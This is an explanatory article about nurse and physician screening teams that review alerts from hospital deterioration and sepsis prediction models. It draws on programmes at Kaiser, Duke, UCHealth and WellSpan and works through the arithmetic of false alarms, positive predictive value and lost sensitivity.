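# Screening teams between hospital prediction models and bedside staff

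## Why hospitals put people between a prediction model and the bedside

Patients on ordinary hospital wards sometimes deteriorate within hours, meaning that they worsen and need unplanned intensive care, go into cardiac arrest or die. One cause is sepsis, an abnormal inflammatory response to infection that can end in organ failure. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes sepsis as the leading cause of death among inpatients in US hospitals. The signs of deterioration often appear hours before anyone calls for help, so many hospitals run prediction models, software that computes a patient's risk of a future event from the electronic health record and raises an alert when the risk is high. Most of these alerts concern patients who do not go on to have the event. Some hospitals therefore have a screening team, often nurses working in another building,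 that receives the alerts first. The team reads each patient's record (chart review) and decides whether to contact the bedside staff, the nurses and physicians directly responsible for the patient.

Many hospitals have a rapid response system. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) divides these systems into an afferent limb, which covers recognising a worsening patient and calling for help, and an efferent limb, which covers the response. The response usually comes from a rapid response team, hospital staff with critical care skills who go to ward patients who may be deteriorating. Recognition used to depend on whichever nurse or physician happened to be looking, and hospitals later added prediction models to make it depend less on chance.

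### From chart to alert

The simplest models are point scores, such as the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), developed by the Royal College of Physicians in London. NEWS gives points for each vital sign outside its normal range (breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, temperature, level of consciousness), and a nurse can add them up on paper. The revised version, NEWS2, still leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results, as *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) points out.

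Statistical models use more information. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the model at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which owns 21 hospitals. It is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and converts the sum into a probability. The developers chose the weights that best fitted the outcomes of 649,418 past hospitalisations. The inputs include laboratory tests, vital signs, neurological status, indexes of acute and chronic illness, and the length of the stay so far. Every hour, the software calculates the risk that the patient will die on the ward or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. Sepsis models are similar. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and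 colleagues, 2020) describes Duke University Hospital's Sepsis Watch, which uses a neural network to turn history, medication, vital signs and laboratory results into a number between 0 and 1 every hour.

A hospital has to choose an alert threshold, the score at which the model raises an alert. Kaiser's threshold corresponds to an 8% risk of the predicted event within 12 hours, so a patient who just reaches it has about a 92% chance of not having the event in that time. A hospital that sets such a threshold expects false alarms, which are alerts for patients who do not go on to have the event. It accepts them because missing a deterioration does far more harm than reviewing a chart unnecessarily.

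### Why most alerts are false

Two measures describe how well an alert works. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event for whom the model raised an alert. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts followed by the event. When the event is rare, a model can have high sensitivity but low positive predictive value.

In the Kaiser data, patients deteriorated in 19,153 of the 649,418 hospitalisations, or about 3 in 100. Take 1,000 patients, then, of whom 30 will deteriorate, and a good model: it raises an alert for 80% of those who deteriorate and for only 10% of those who do not. That gives 24 true alerts. But 970 patients stay well, and 10% of them is 97. Of 121 alerts, one in five is true. The same model with the same error rates gives very different results as the event becomes more or less common:

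| Patients per 1,000 who deteriorate | True alerts | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 240 | 70 | 77% |
| 30 | 24 | 97 | 20% |
| 5 | 4 | about 100 | 4% |

The bottom row is closer to ward practice than it may look. When software recomputes a 12-hour risk every hour, each prediction covers only half a day, and very few patients on a ward deteriorate in any given half-day.

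*Predicting sepsis onset using a machine learned causal probabilistic network algorithm* reports an area under the curve of 0.950 for its sepsis model, which means that in 95% of random pairs, the patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than the patient who did not. Few models rank patients better, but this one still produced between 2.5 and 9.9 false alarms for each true one, depending on the threshold. Point scores can produce many more. In *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues (2022) found that staff at an English hospital following the national rule (urgent review at a score of 5 or more) would have to evaluate 52 alerts to find one patient who went on to have a bad outcome, and that the rule would pick up fewer than half of such patients. Lowering the threshold enough to gain ten percentage points of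 sensitivity would double the number of alerts.

An alert counts as a false alarm if it leads to treatment that prevents the event. Sepsis alerts are also hard to classify because experts who review the same cases often disagree about who had sepsis. Neither problem comes close to explaining ratios like 52 to 1.

Each false alarm also takes staff time. A rapid response nurse at Kaiser's hospital in Modesto told the magazine of National Nurses United, a nurses' union, that he could spend close to an hour following up on false alerts, with a call to the physician and a report for each one. This is one nurse's estimate in a union publication, but the steps he lists do take work. After many false alarms, staff tend to ignore alerts or answer them late, which is called alert fatigue. This is a fairly sensible adaptation when most alerts are false, but it means staff may also miss the rare true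 alert or respond to it too slowly.

### Duke's early warning score alert

The clearest account of the problem is *Minimal Impact of Implemented Early Warning Score and Best Practice Alert* (Bedoya, Clement and colleagues, 2019), which describes how Duke's health system in North Carolina built NEWS into its electronic record at an academic hospital and a community hospital. The record system calculated the score and, if it was 7 or more, sent an alert to the patient's own nurse without anyone screening it first. The nurse clicked to acknowledge the alert.

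Bedoya and colleagues compared 42,402 patients from the year before the change with 42,920 from a year after it. The software raised 175,357 alerts, or about 480 a day if all of them fell in that later year. An event followed within 12 hours of 7.4% of alerts at the community hospital and 2.2% at the academic one, where nurses received about 45 alerts for each one that came before an event. Sendak and colleagues report that the pop-up fired more than 100 times a day for certain high-risk patients and that 86% of the notifications were "canceled".

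Bedoya and colleagues concluded that frontline nurses "generally ignored" the score. A review by Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026), *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, goes further and gives the 86% as the share of alerts that nurses ignored. But cancelling a pop-up doesn't prove that the nurse ignored it, because a nurse who has just left the bedside and already knows whether the patient is ill will cancel it too.

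Patients did not do detectably better or worse after the change. The study's main outcome was transfer to intensive care or death. The adjusted hazard ratio (the rate of that outcome after the change divided by the rate before it) was 0.94 at the academic hospital and 0.90 at the community hospital. Both confidence intervals include 1, which would mean no change, but they extend down to 0.84 and 0.77, so the study may have missed a modest benefit.

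Other hospitals have mostly had similar results with early warning scores. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* (2025) notes that neither systematic reviews nor randomised trials have found a clear clinical benefit, and argues that a score has to add something to what staff can already see. *Implementation of an Electronic National Early Warning System to Decrease Clinical Deterioration* describes an exception, a tertiary medical centre where adverse events fell from 6.06% to 5.51% of hospitalisations after it introduced an electronic NEWS. The study compared successive periods, so other changes at the hospital may account for part of the fall.

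Duke's failure alone doesn't justify a screening team, because the score was poor as well as unwelcome, and it predicted better when Bedoya and colleagues refitted it to the hospitals' own data. Software can also reduce the number of alerts. Capan, Hoover and colleagues ran three sets of rules for triggering and muting alerts on past records from three hospital units and found that the number and frequency of alerts depended heavily on the rules. A hospital can also raise the alert threshold, but it will then miss more patients. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* accepted a sensitivity of about 40% to keep the number of alerts manageable, and Kaiser's model has a sensitivity of 49%.

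The Duke Institute for Health Innovation acknowledges that the NEWS alert failed and caused significant alarm fatigue. In May 2025 Duke began using a new deterioration model, and it also changed who receives the alerts and how they are muted. Each alert now goes to a nurse on a hospital-wide response team, and the software then sends no more alerts about that patient for six hours. Duke had already taken a similar approach to sepsis, having a nurse screen the Sepsis Watch alerts and telephone the physician.

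### Who receives the alert first

The bedside nurse is the obvious person to receive a model's alerts, and Duke's experience has not ruled that out. The University of California San Diego sent its sepsis alerts to emergency department nurses, who decided whether to tell the physician. Boussina and colleagues (2024) explain in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* that nurses open patients' charts often, while an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at once and would see the pop-up only on opening the right chart. The nurses passed on about 55% of the alerts, so they were filtering them much as a screening team does, but between their other tasks and for patients they could see.

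Sending the alert straight to a physician saves a step, because the physician can order treatment. But it also interrupts the person who is hardest to reach, and most alerts don't call for any orders.

A rapid response nurse on site can read the chart and then walk to the bed. At Duke Raleigh Hospital, the nurse who receives the page reviews the chart and briefly assesses the patient at the bedside. If the patient is actively deteriorating, the nurse calls a rapid response and confers with the attending physician. If the nurse is only concerned, they tell the bedside nurse and the physician on first call. The weakness of this arrangement is that screening competes with the nurse's other work. Sendak and colleagues had to design Sepsis Watch around nurses who were caring for patients all over the hospital and might have to drop the screening for an emergency.

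Kaiser uses remote nurses, who have no other patients to distract them and can cover several hospitals as one group. It hid the scores from ward staff to limit alert fatigue. But remote nurses see only what others have entered in the record. They can't see that a patient with an unremarkable chart might look grey and frightened, or that one with an alarming chart might be sitting up and eating lunch. A virtual centre with physicians on its staff, such as UCHealth's in Colorado, has the same limitation, though it can bring more expertise to a doubtful case.

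Each extra person in the chain adds some delay before escalation (passing the alert to someone who can examine or treat the patient) and creates another point where a true alert can get lost.

### Three jobs of a screening team

People who argue for screening teams usually want them to discard false alarms. For example, a screener might read the chart of a patient flagged for a fast pulse, find that the patient has just returned from physiotherapy, and close the alert. Bedside staff then receive fewer alerts, and if screeners can tell true alerts from false ones, a larger share of those alerts are true. If screeners cannot, they also discard true alerts, and bedside staff never learn about them.

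A team can also add context to the alerts it passes on, which helps even if it discards none of them. Automated alerts tend to contain little information. One alert in *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* (2026) read in full "NEWS Alert Score of X, Bed XX", and Duke's current page gives little more than the patient's number, the bed, the risk category and the time. A screener can phone the ward to say that the patient's blood pressure has drifted down since noon and that nobody has repeated the lactate test, which gives staff something to act on. Software may take over some of this work, as Duke is considering adding flags to its pages that indicate why a patient may be deteriorating.

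The team's remaining job is to check that bedside staff acted. Kaiser's remote nurses keep monitoring a patient's record after calling the hospital, to check that the response meets the programme's standards. When Duke's clinicians reviewed their own sepsis cases, they thought most of the failures were in follow-up rather than detection. The federal treatment standard for sepsis calls for dozens of steps within six hours, and a busy emergency department can start antibiotics promptly but forget the repeat blood test. A team that tracks those steps would be useful even if the model never raised a false alarm.

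## What screeners do: reports from working programmes

Most public information about screening teams comes from the hospital systems that run them. These accounts describe procedures in detail but give little data on how well the screening itself works, and their writers have an interest in making the programmes look good. The fullest accounts are of the Advance Alert Monitor programme at Kaiser Permanente Northern California.

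### One alert at Kaiser

Kaiser's hourly score covers every adult on a ward except patients who have chosen comfort care only. When a patient's risk over the next 12 hours reaches 8%, an alert appears on a dashboard. The remote nurses, whose job title is virtual quality nurse consultant, watch the dashboard day and night for all 21 hospitals.

A remote nurse reads the patient's record and telephones the rapid response nurse at the patient's hospital. Kaiser Permanente allows an hour for the review and the call, according to slides by Vincent Liu, one of the programme's researchers. *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a summary on PSNet, the federal agency AHRQ's patient safety website, adds that the remote nurse reports the significant findings from the chart and the two nurses review the alert together.

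Within three hours of the alert, the rapid response nurse talks to the patient's own nurse, takes a fresh set of vital signs and calls the physician. The physician has until six hours after the alert to evaluate the patient and tell the team the plan. According to Escobar and colleagues, the physician can start a rescue protocol (which may include an early move to intensive care), ask for an urgent palliative care consultation, or do both. Palliative care, which focuses on comfort and what the patient wants from treatment, is part of the workflow because some patients who reach the threshold are near the end of life and may not want intensive care. The remote nurse later reviews the record to see whether all this happened, and checks in with the rapid response nurse.

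Liu's slides illustrate the process with a patient called Roger, who may be a teaching example. The software raises an alert six hours after his admission. The rapid response nurse, the bedside nurse and the covering physician evaluate him and write down what would justify escalation. They leave him on the ward, but the evaluation puts him on a list of patients to see again. At 7 the next morning, the rapid response nurse on the new shift visits him because of the earlier alert. He is still confused, his breathing is worse, and a blood test shows that he is retaining carbon dioxide. By 8 the nurse has called the intensive care team, which agrees to admit him. Doctors later find and drain an abscess, and he goes home.

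These alerts concern events up to 12 hours away, so they can have deadlines of three or six hours, which would be far too long for a cardiac arrest. *Incorporating an Early Detection System Into Routine Clinical Practice* (Dummett, Adams and colleagues, 2016) describes how staff at Kaiser's two pilot hospitals ranked the alerts third, after cardiac arrests and ordinary rapid response calls. An hour of screening is a minor delay if the event is ten hours away and a serious one if it is two hours away. Staff can't tell from the score how soon the event might come, because 8% is the risk of an event at any point in the 12 hours.

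AHRQ PSNet reports that rapid response nurses have met the programme's standards more than 90% of the time. Kaiser measures this by checking whether the nurse used a standard shortcut to insert a note in the electronic record within three hours of the alert. The figure therefore shows that nurses usually wrote the note on time. Most of them had presumably seen the patient, but the figure doesn't show whether the assessment was any good or changed the treatment. Escobar and colleagues acknowledge that they could not identify exactly what clinicians did after an alert, or when.

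The remote nurse has no patients to care for but still does a lot of clerical work and faces distractions. Liu's slides show the nurse moving between the alert display, the electronic record, a spreadsheet and the telephone to check for new alerts, confirm that this is the right patient, record the call, look up earlier alerts, and document that someone on site intervened. The slides describe this as a "highly disrupted workflow" and mention old, buggy code and periodic brownouts. Kaiser has since moved the score calculation into its main record system, which may have removed some of these problems.

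### How many alerts and how many nurses

At the 8% threshold, Kaiser's model generates one new alert a day for every 35 patients. *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020) reports that the remote team handled about 16,000 alerts a year by 2020. That is about 44 a day across the 21 hospitals, or roughly two per hospital per day and fewer than two an hour for the whole team.

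These numbers are very low compared with the roughly 480 alerts a day that Duke's early warning score may have produced at two hospitals. Kaiser avoided most of that burden before remote nurses reviewed any charts, by using a better model and a high threshold. However, with a sensitivity of 49%, the model raises no alert for about half of the patients who deteriorate, so no remote nurse will call about them. Ward staff still have to notice those patients and call for help.

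AHRQ PSNet reports a staffing level of 4.2 full-time rapid response nurses per hospital. At 40 hours a week each, that is just enough to keep one nurse on duty at all times, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Across 21 hospitals it comes to about 88 full-time posts. These nurses have no regular patients. They answer the alerts and otherwise make rounds of high-risk patients, and at two alerts a day they have time for both.

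AHRQ PSNet gives no matching figure for the remote nurses, but with so few alerts the remote team is probably much smaller than the group of nurses on site. A hospital that copies the programme by setting up a remote team and sending the calls to whichever nurse is free would therefore leave out most of the staff. Kaiser's leaders learned this in the pilot, and their plan for the other 19 hospitals included a formal budget request for properly staffed rapid response teams. Escobar and colleagues also point out that Kaiser spreads the cost of remote monitoring over 21 hospitals and that the approach may not be feasible for many others.

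### Why Kaiser hid the scores

Kaiser didn't start with a screening team. In November 2013 it began a pilot at its hospitals in South San Francisco and Sacramento, where clinicians could see the scores themselves. When it extended the programme to the other hospitals from August 2016, it changed several things at once:

| | Two-hospital pilot | Later programme |
|---|---|---|
| New scores | Every 6 hours | Every hour |
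| Who sees them | Physicians and rapid response nurses | Remote nurses |
| Who reviews an alert first | Rapid response nurse on site | Remote nurse |
| Reported sensitivity at the 8% threshold | About 25% | 49% |

Hourly scoring gives the software more chances to detect a patient whose condition is changing, which may explain part of the rise in sensitivity. The two figures come from different analyses, so the comparison is rough.

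In the pilot, the score appeared when a clinician opened the chart, next to separate scores for physiological instability and chronic illness. A rapid response nurse checked the scores every six hours. If a patient had reached the threshold, the nurse went to the bedside, took vital signs, and told the physician, the social worker and the patient's own nurse. The physician then reviewed the chart and saw the patient. Clinicians had agreed in advance to a workload of 10 to 12 evaluations for each patient who went on to deteriorate.

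The pilot staff had problems that a better model would not have fixed. The two hospitals had to run the six-hour cycle at different times of day to suit their physicians' rounds. Soon after the start, the software raised an alert for a patient who had just left intensive care, and the team discovered that no protocol specified which physicians were responsible for such patients. The rules for alerts at shift changes had to be revised several times. Documentation was more troublesome still, because the first template was a long checklist covering every organ system, which annoyed physicians who already knew the patient. More than 30 versions later, the template was a short note recording the main risk and the plan. Dummett and colleagues were still not fully satisfied with it. They suspected that a warning about the next 12 hours didn't feel urgent enough for people to write down what they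 had done about it.

Visible scores also had an unplanned benefit. Some clinicians began to act on patients whose scores were rising but still below the threshold, which Dummett and colleagues call "chasing the alert". Some of those patients stabilised and never reached the threshold. In other cases the software raised an alert, and the response team arrived to hear that the situation was already under control.

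Kaiser gave this up when it took the scores off clinicians' screens to limit alert fatigue. AHRQ PSNet also describes the remote team as a way to standardise monitoring across hospitals. Both reasons are sensible for a system that was about to calculate scores six times as often at ten times as many hospitals. But the pilot reports show no sign of alert fatigue. Dummett and colleagues say that no one suggested stopping the system and that other Kaiser hospitals were asking for it, although they had not formally surveyed clinicians. Hiding the scores looks like a precaution, and Kaiser hasn't published a comparison of the two arrangements that would show whether the benefits outweighed the loss.

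Liu's slides quote Thu-Thuy Bui, a rapid response nurse at Kaiser's Santa Clara hospital. She praises the programme for getting nurses to patients earlier, but wants to see the scores directly so that she and her colleagues can improve their own screening. One compromise could be to show the scores to rapid response nurses but not to ward staff. Rapid response nurses already receive the alerts, so seeing the scores wouldn't add any interruptions.

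### UCHealth: screeners who can start treatment

UCHealth, a Colorado system with 12 hospitals, gives its remote team much more authority. The trade magazine Healthcare Innovation reported in 2021 that when UCHealth sent sepsis alerts to bedside staff, it ran into alarm fatigue, and some cases were still badly delayed. In 2018 UCHealth began moving the work to its Virtual Health Center, whose critical care staff already supported smaller hospitals. By March 2020 the sepsis programme covered 1,250 beds across all of UCHealth's hospitals.

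*UCHealth's virtual health center* (Goldberg, Kao and colleagues, 2024) describes a dashboard with four risk tools. Two are proprietary models from Epic, the company that makes the hospitals' electronic record. One is for sepsis and the other is for general deterioration. The third tool is the shock index, which is the pulse divided by the systolic blood pressure, and the fourth is an index of respiratory distress. Some patients also wear sensors that measure vital signs continuously, whereas ward staff might measure them every four hours. The remote nurse can therefore see a fast pulse or a low blood pressure before the bedside nurse has confirmed the reading. This gains time, but the remote nurse is sometimes working from data that nobody has checked.

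Each nurse can review the data of 50 to 75 patients in a shift. If the shift lasts 12 hours, that is one patient every 10 to 14 minutes, which is enough time to look at the chart properly. Goldberg and colleagues also report that one virtual intensive care nurse watched 100 patients in 2017, and that each nurse now watches 1,000. This larger figure counts all the patients whose data flow through the software while a nurse is on duty to respond, including those whose data no nurse examines. If the same nurse did both jobs, about 19 out of every 20 patients would get no individual review during the shift. The larger figure therefore reflects how much the centre relies on its software to choose which patients a person should look at.

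The centre also has physicians trained in emergency medicine and intensive care, who can order fluids, antibiotics and other urgent treatment remotely. At first the remote team only told the local team that a patient was deteriorating and followed what happened. Later it began telling the local team about the patient's condition and the treatment it had already started. Local clinicians could examine the patient and either change the orders or keep them. Goldberg and colleagues call this a change from "opt in" to "opt out". In Healthcare Innovation's earlier, more cautious account, the remote physician works with the local one and is authorised to start sepsis treatment if needed, for instance when the bedside team isn't available.

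The case for opting out is that sepsis treatment is urgent and complicated. Christopher Davis, the centre's medical director for virtual health at the time, counted about 140 separate tasks in the six-hour treatment window. Staff at a quiet community hospital may rarely perform them, whereas the remote team saw 15 to 20 sepsis alerts a day. The first dose of antibiotics also no longer has to wait for a local physician who is busy with another emergency.

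But the change also makes a false alarm more harmful. At Kaiser a false alarm wastes some of a nurse's time, while at UCHealth the patient may get unnecessary antibiotics, or fluids that could harm someone with a failing heart, unless a local clinician steps in. The opt-out exists because busy clinicians will be tempted to let orders stand, so the patient's safety depends on the remote team's judgement.

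Goldberg and colleagues say that UCHealth established this judgement before it changed the rule. The remote team communicated every case to the local team, reviewed it for accuracy and timing, and shared the results when the local team had disagreed about sepsis. Goldberg and colleagues give no error rate. This kind of review can show how often the remote team was right when it called, but counting the septic patients it had looked at and passed over would require going back through the cases in which it didn't call.

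Richard Zane, UCHealth's chief innovation officer, told Healthcare Innovation that the programme eliminated 180,000 bedside alarms in its first three months (about 2,000 a day). Remote nurses who read and discarded that many one at a time could have done little else, so most of the reduction probably came from turning the bedside alerts off. The reduction is still a relief for bedside nurses, but it isn't evidence that the screeners can tell true alerts from false ones.

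UCHealth reports lower sepsis mortality since the programme began, but Katherine Howell, its chief nursing executive, recalled that the beginning was hard for bedside nurses, who had been used to more control. Goldberg and colleagues say that recruiting and keeping remote staff remains difficult. Davis warned that building such a centre for sepsis alone "doesn't work" financially, because the cost has to be shared among several services.

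### WellSpan: the same job on site and at a distance

WellSpan Health, an eight-hospital system in Pennsylvania, tried an on-site team before a remote one. AHRQ PSNet's *Remote Response Team and Customized Alert Settings Help Improve Management of Sepsis* (2023) describes both. The on-site nurses responded to patients with possible sepsis, and at first more patients received the recommended treatment and fewer died. Then the team took on other duties and the improvement didn't last.

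WellSpan replaced it with the Central Alerts Team, a small group of remote nurses with emergency and critical care experience who work around the clock. Each alert enters the queue of an available nurse. The nurse evaluates the patient's data and recommends a response to the physician or bedside nurse by phone or secure chat, then watches the record to make sure tests and antibiotics follow on time. WellSpan found that the remote team needed fewer than half as many staff as on-site response teams.

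The alerts come from preset limits on vital signs and laboratory results, so they flag signs of sepsis that are already present rather than a future risk, but the screener's task is much the same. WellSpan also used the early months to improve the rules. For example, the team switched the alerts off for the period just after surgery, when patients' vital signs often look like sepsis. A change like this removes a whole class of false alarms that screeners would otherwise have to discard by hand.

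Over a 28-month study, the share of patients who received the full set of recommended sepsis treatments rose from about 50% to about 90%. Response times, which had been over an hour, fell by 12 to 15 minutes. In the last 12 months, the median monthly mortality at four hospitals was 5.29%, against an expected 7.75%. The number of sepsis diagnoses at WellSpan didn't change, which makes it less likely that the mortality rate was low just because closer screening had added mild cases to the count. The unchanged number also suggests that the team did more to speed up treatment than to find patients whom staff would have missed.

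The expected rate is a calculation, though, and the summary describes no comparison hospitals without the programme. WellSpan's staff attributed 64% of the fall in mortality to better compliance with the treatment standard, but that estimate depends on adjusting for everything else that changed. The evidence about staffing is more convincing, because the on-site team was doing well until it was given other work. The nurses' distance from the patient may matter less than whether they can be pulled off the alerts to do other work.

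### How many alerts screeners discard

The Kaiser trial report, the two AHRQ summaries and UCHealth's own account give no figure for the share of alerts that screeners close without contacting anyone. At Kaiser, it isn't clear that the remote nurses close any alerts this way.

Accounts of the programme differ on whether the remote nurse contacts the hospital after every alert. Escobar and colleagues write that when a score reached the threshold, the nurses "performed an initial chart review and contacted the rapid-response nurse". Paulson and colleagues describe the same sequence, and neither account mentions a decision not to call. Liu's slides list the remote nurse's tasks, with no step for closing an alert. AHRQ PSNet describes the call as conditional, with the nurse alerting the hospital if the score and the chart review "confirm signs of potential clinical deterioration". Kaiser Permanente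 gives both versions in an article about an award for the programme, first saying that the remote staff immediately contact the local team when an alert occurs, and a few paragraphs later that they determine "if on-site intervention is needed".

The descriptions by the people who built the programme deserve more weight than AHRQ's summary, which also misidentifies the two pilot hospitals as the trial's intervention group. But the accounts may also differ because they describe different periods, since a programme can begin by passing on every alert and later let experienced nurses use their judgement. Kaiser Permanente's *A model of excellence* (2025) describes the alerts as going to the rapid response nurses at local hospitals and doesn't mention the remote nurses. Because it is a short article honouring the intensive care nurses at one hospital, that omission is weak evidence that Kaiser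 has changed the programme.

The 16,000 reported alerts are probably the ones that the remote nurses receive, so the number of calls the nurses make could be anything up to that. Escobar and colleagues counted about 153,000 ward hospitalisations a year at 19 hospitals, with an average stay of about three and a half days, so roughly 1,500 patients were on the wards at any time. At one alert a day for every 35 patients, the model would raise about 15,000 alerts a year, which is close to the reported figure.

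Bui, the Santa Clara nurse, receives alerts from the remote nurses and estimated that about 20% turn out to be real. In the pilot, only one evaluation in 10 to 12 was of a patient who went on to deteriorate. The difference doesn't show whether the remote nurses filtered out many false alerts or none, because the two figures probably count different things. A nurse would probably call an alert real if the patient was ill and needed something done, while the pilot counted only patients who went on to have the predicted event.

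It matters which description is right. If the remote nurses pass on everything, their role is to add context and check on follow-up. The high threshold and the rapid response nurse, who sees the patient first, then protect ward staff from false alarms. If the remote nurses discard alerts, they save their colleagues some visits, but each discarded alert concerns a patient with at least an 8% risk of deteriorating within 12 hours. Because Kaiser hides the scores, no one at that patient's hospital would know that the software had raised an alert.

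At Houston Methodist, an eight-hospital system in Texas, technicians dismissed about half of the alerts they reviewed, though these were a simpler kind of alert, triggered when a vital sign crossed a limit (Nguyen, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Wireless Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Across an 8-Hospital Health System*). The readings come from a chest patch that continuously measures heart rate, breathing rate and skin temperature in about 2,700 beds. A technician in a central monitoring room either dismisses each alert or sends it to a remote intensive care nurse, who can then notify the bedside nurse or call out the emergency team.

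Houston Methodist also changed the limits as staff reported which alerts were useless. It stopped issuing alerts for skin temperature alone, lowered the minimum breathing rate from 11 to 8 breaths a minute because sleeping patients kept setting off the alert, and raised the maximum heart rate from 115 to 120. The share of alerts that screeners discard therefore depends on the rules as well as the screeners. A hospital with badly chosen limits can report an impressive discard rate because many of its alerts are easy to dismiss.

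The emergency nurses in San Diego, who screened sepsis alerts for patients they could see, passed on about 55% and discarded about 45%, a similar share. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the alerts, patients and screeners were all different. Both figures measure how much work the screeners saved their colleagues. To judge whether the screeners discarded the right alerts, a hospital would also need to count how many of the patients whose alerts were discarded later deteriorated.

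## The arithmetic of two screens in a row

Two screeners who discard the same share of alerts can affect patients very differently, depending on which alerts they discard. Simple arithmetic is enough to work out how much this matters and how many mistakes a screener can make before the hospital would do better without one.

### What the second screen changes

Suppose a screener passes on a share *a* of the true alerts and a share *b* of the false alarms. Bedside staff hear about a deteriorating patient only if the model raises an alert and the screener passes it on, so:

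combined sensitivity = the model's sensitivity × *a*

Since *a* can't be more than 1, a screener can't raise sensitivity while the alert threshold stays the same. At best, the screener passes on every true alert and sensitivity is unchanged.

The effect on positive predictive value depends on both shares. If the model raises T true alerts and F false alarms a day, bedside staff receive *a*T true alerts and *b*F false alarms:

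new positive predictive value = *a*T / (*a*T + *b*F)

Screening multiplies the ratio of true alerts to false alarms by *a*/*b*, so the positive predictive value rises only if the screener passes on a larger share of the true alerts than of the false alarms.

A group of hospitals with 700 ward patients would get 20 alerts a day from a model like Kaiser's, which raises one alert a day for every 35 patients and has a sensitivity of 49%. The other inputs in this example are assumptions: 3 of the 20 alerts are true, and the screener passes on 95% of true alerts and 30% of false alarms. Bedside staff then receive 2.85 true alerts and 5.1 false alarms, or about 8 alerts a day. Interruptions fall by 60%, positive predictive value rises from 15% to 36%, and sensitivity falls from 49% to 46.6%. The screener discards about 79 false alarms for each true alert lost.

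Other screeners would produce different results from the same 20 alerts:

| Screener | True alerts passed on | False alarms passed on | Alerts a day at the bedside | Positive predictive value | Combined sensitivity | True alerts dropped a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | all | all | 20 | 15% | 49% | 0 |
| Cautious | 99% | 60% | 13 | 23% | 48.5% | 11 |
| Worked example | 95% | 30% | 8 | 36% | 46.6% | 55 |
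| Strict | 80% | 10% | 4 | 59% | 39.2% | 219 |
| Picks at random | 40% | 40% | 8 | 15% | 19.6% | 657 |

The random screener and the one in the worked example both cut interruptions by 60%, but the random screener drops twelve times as many true alerts.

*Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* recommends judging a score by its sensitivity together with a measure of workload, such as positive predictive value or the number of patients staff must evaluate to find one true case. A screening team can be judged the same way. In the worked example, the team reduces the number of patients bedside staff evaluate for each true case from 6.7 to 2.8, but lowers sensitivity by 2.4 percentage points.

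### How realistic the 15% is

The assumption that 3 alerts in 20 are true fits Kaiser's development data fairly well. *Development and validation of an electronic medical record-based alert score* (Kipnis, Turk and colleagues, 2016) used 48.7 million hourly observations, or about 2.03 million patient-days. At one alert for every 35 patient-days, the model would have raised about 58,000 alerts. It detected 49% of 19,153 deteriorations, or about 9,400, which gives a positive predictive value of about 16%. At the same rate, 700 patients would have 6.6 deteriorations a day, of which the model would detect 3.2.

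This calculation is rough, and the answer depends on how long staff wait for the event before they call an alert false. Kipnis and colleagues report that about half of the alerts came within 12 hours of the event and almost two thirds within 24 hours. If the 16% includes earlier alerts, only about 8% of all alerts came in the 12 hours before an event. That is close to the 8 to 10% in Kaiser's pilot, where Dummett and colleagues reported 10 to 12 evaluations for each true case. The share is higher over a whole hospital stay. Escobar and colleagues found that, at hospitals that had not yet started the programme, 20.9% of patients who reached the threshold went to intensive care at some point in their stay.

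So 15% is reasonable if an alert counts as true even when it comes a day or more in advance, and generous if only the next 12 hours count. At 9%, the same screener would forward about 7 alerts a day instead of 8, with a positive predictive value of 24% instead of 36%. Sensitivity would still fall by 5% of its value, because that loss depends only on *a*.

### When the screener and the model read the same chart

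The shares *a* and *b* describe how the screener handles patients the model has already flagged. Multiplying the model's accuracy by the screener's accuracy on ordinary charts works only if the two make their mistakes independently, and they probably don't, because they use much of the same information.

A hospital might test a screener on charts from randomly chosen ward patients and find that the screener wrongly worries about 10% of those who stay well. If the screener's errors were independent of the model's, the screener would pass on 10% of the model's 17 daily false alarms, or 1.7 a day. But the model flagged those 17 patients because of findings such as a fast pulse or a worsening blood test, which will worry a nurse as well. The screener may therefore pass on 30% of the false alarms, or 5.1 a day, which is three times the number expected from the test on randomly chosen patients.

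Among patients who do deteriorate, the overlap helps because those with alerts tend to have more alarming charts than those the model missed. A screener will therefore recognise a larger share of the patients with alerts than of deteriorating patients in general, so multiplying the two sensitivities would underestimate the combined sensitivity. In the extreme case, a screener who weighed the same numbers in the same way as the model would forward every alert, true or false, and screening would only cause delay.

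A screener needs information that the model lacks, for example to catch wrong entries in the record. *Incorporating a real-time automatic alerting system based on electronic medical records* describes a hospital whose system issued 7,523 alerts in about a year. The rapid response team took on 14.8% of them. Recording errors, mostly data-entry mistakes by staff, accounted for about 67% of the false alarms. A screener reading the chart sees the same wrong entry that triggered the alert. Some mistakes are obvious from the chart, such as a pulse of 18 between readings of 82 and 84, but if the wrong number is plausible, somebody has to measure the patient again.

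Written notes can supply some of the missing information. Kaiser's model uses coded data, whereas a nurse can also read that a patient "looks worse than this morning". Sadanandan (2026), in *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU*, tested whether text improves a model's predictions. Adding radiology reports to vital signs and laboratory values raised the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average positive predictive value across all thresholds, from 0.137 to 0.191. The reports alone predicted hardly better than chance. A weak source can help a strong one if it contains different information, but such a large gain from a nearly useless source is surprising, and the larger model's extra complexity may explain part of it. The data also come from intensive care, and a third of the stays had no radiology reports. The study left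 out nursing and physician notes, so it gives only a hint of what a ward nurse might gain from reading them.

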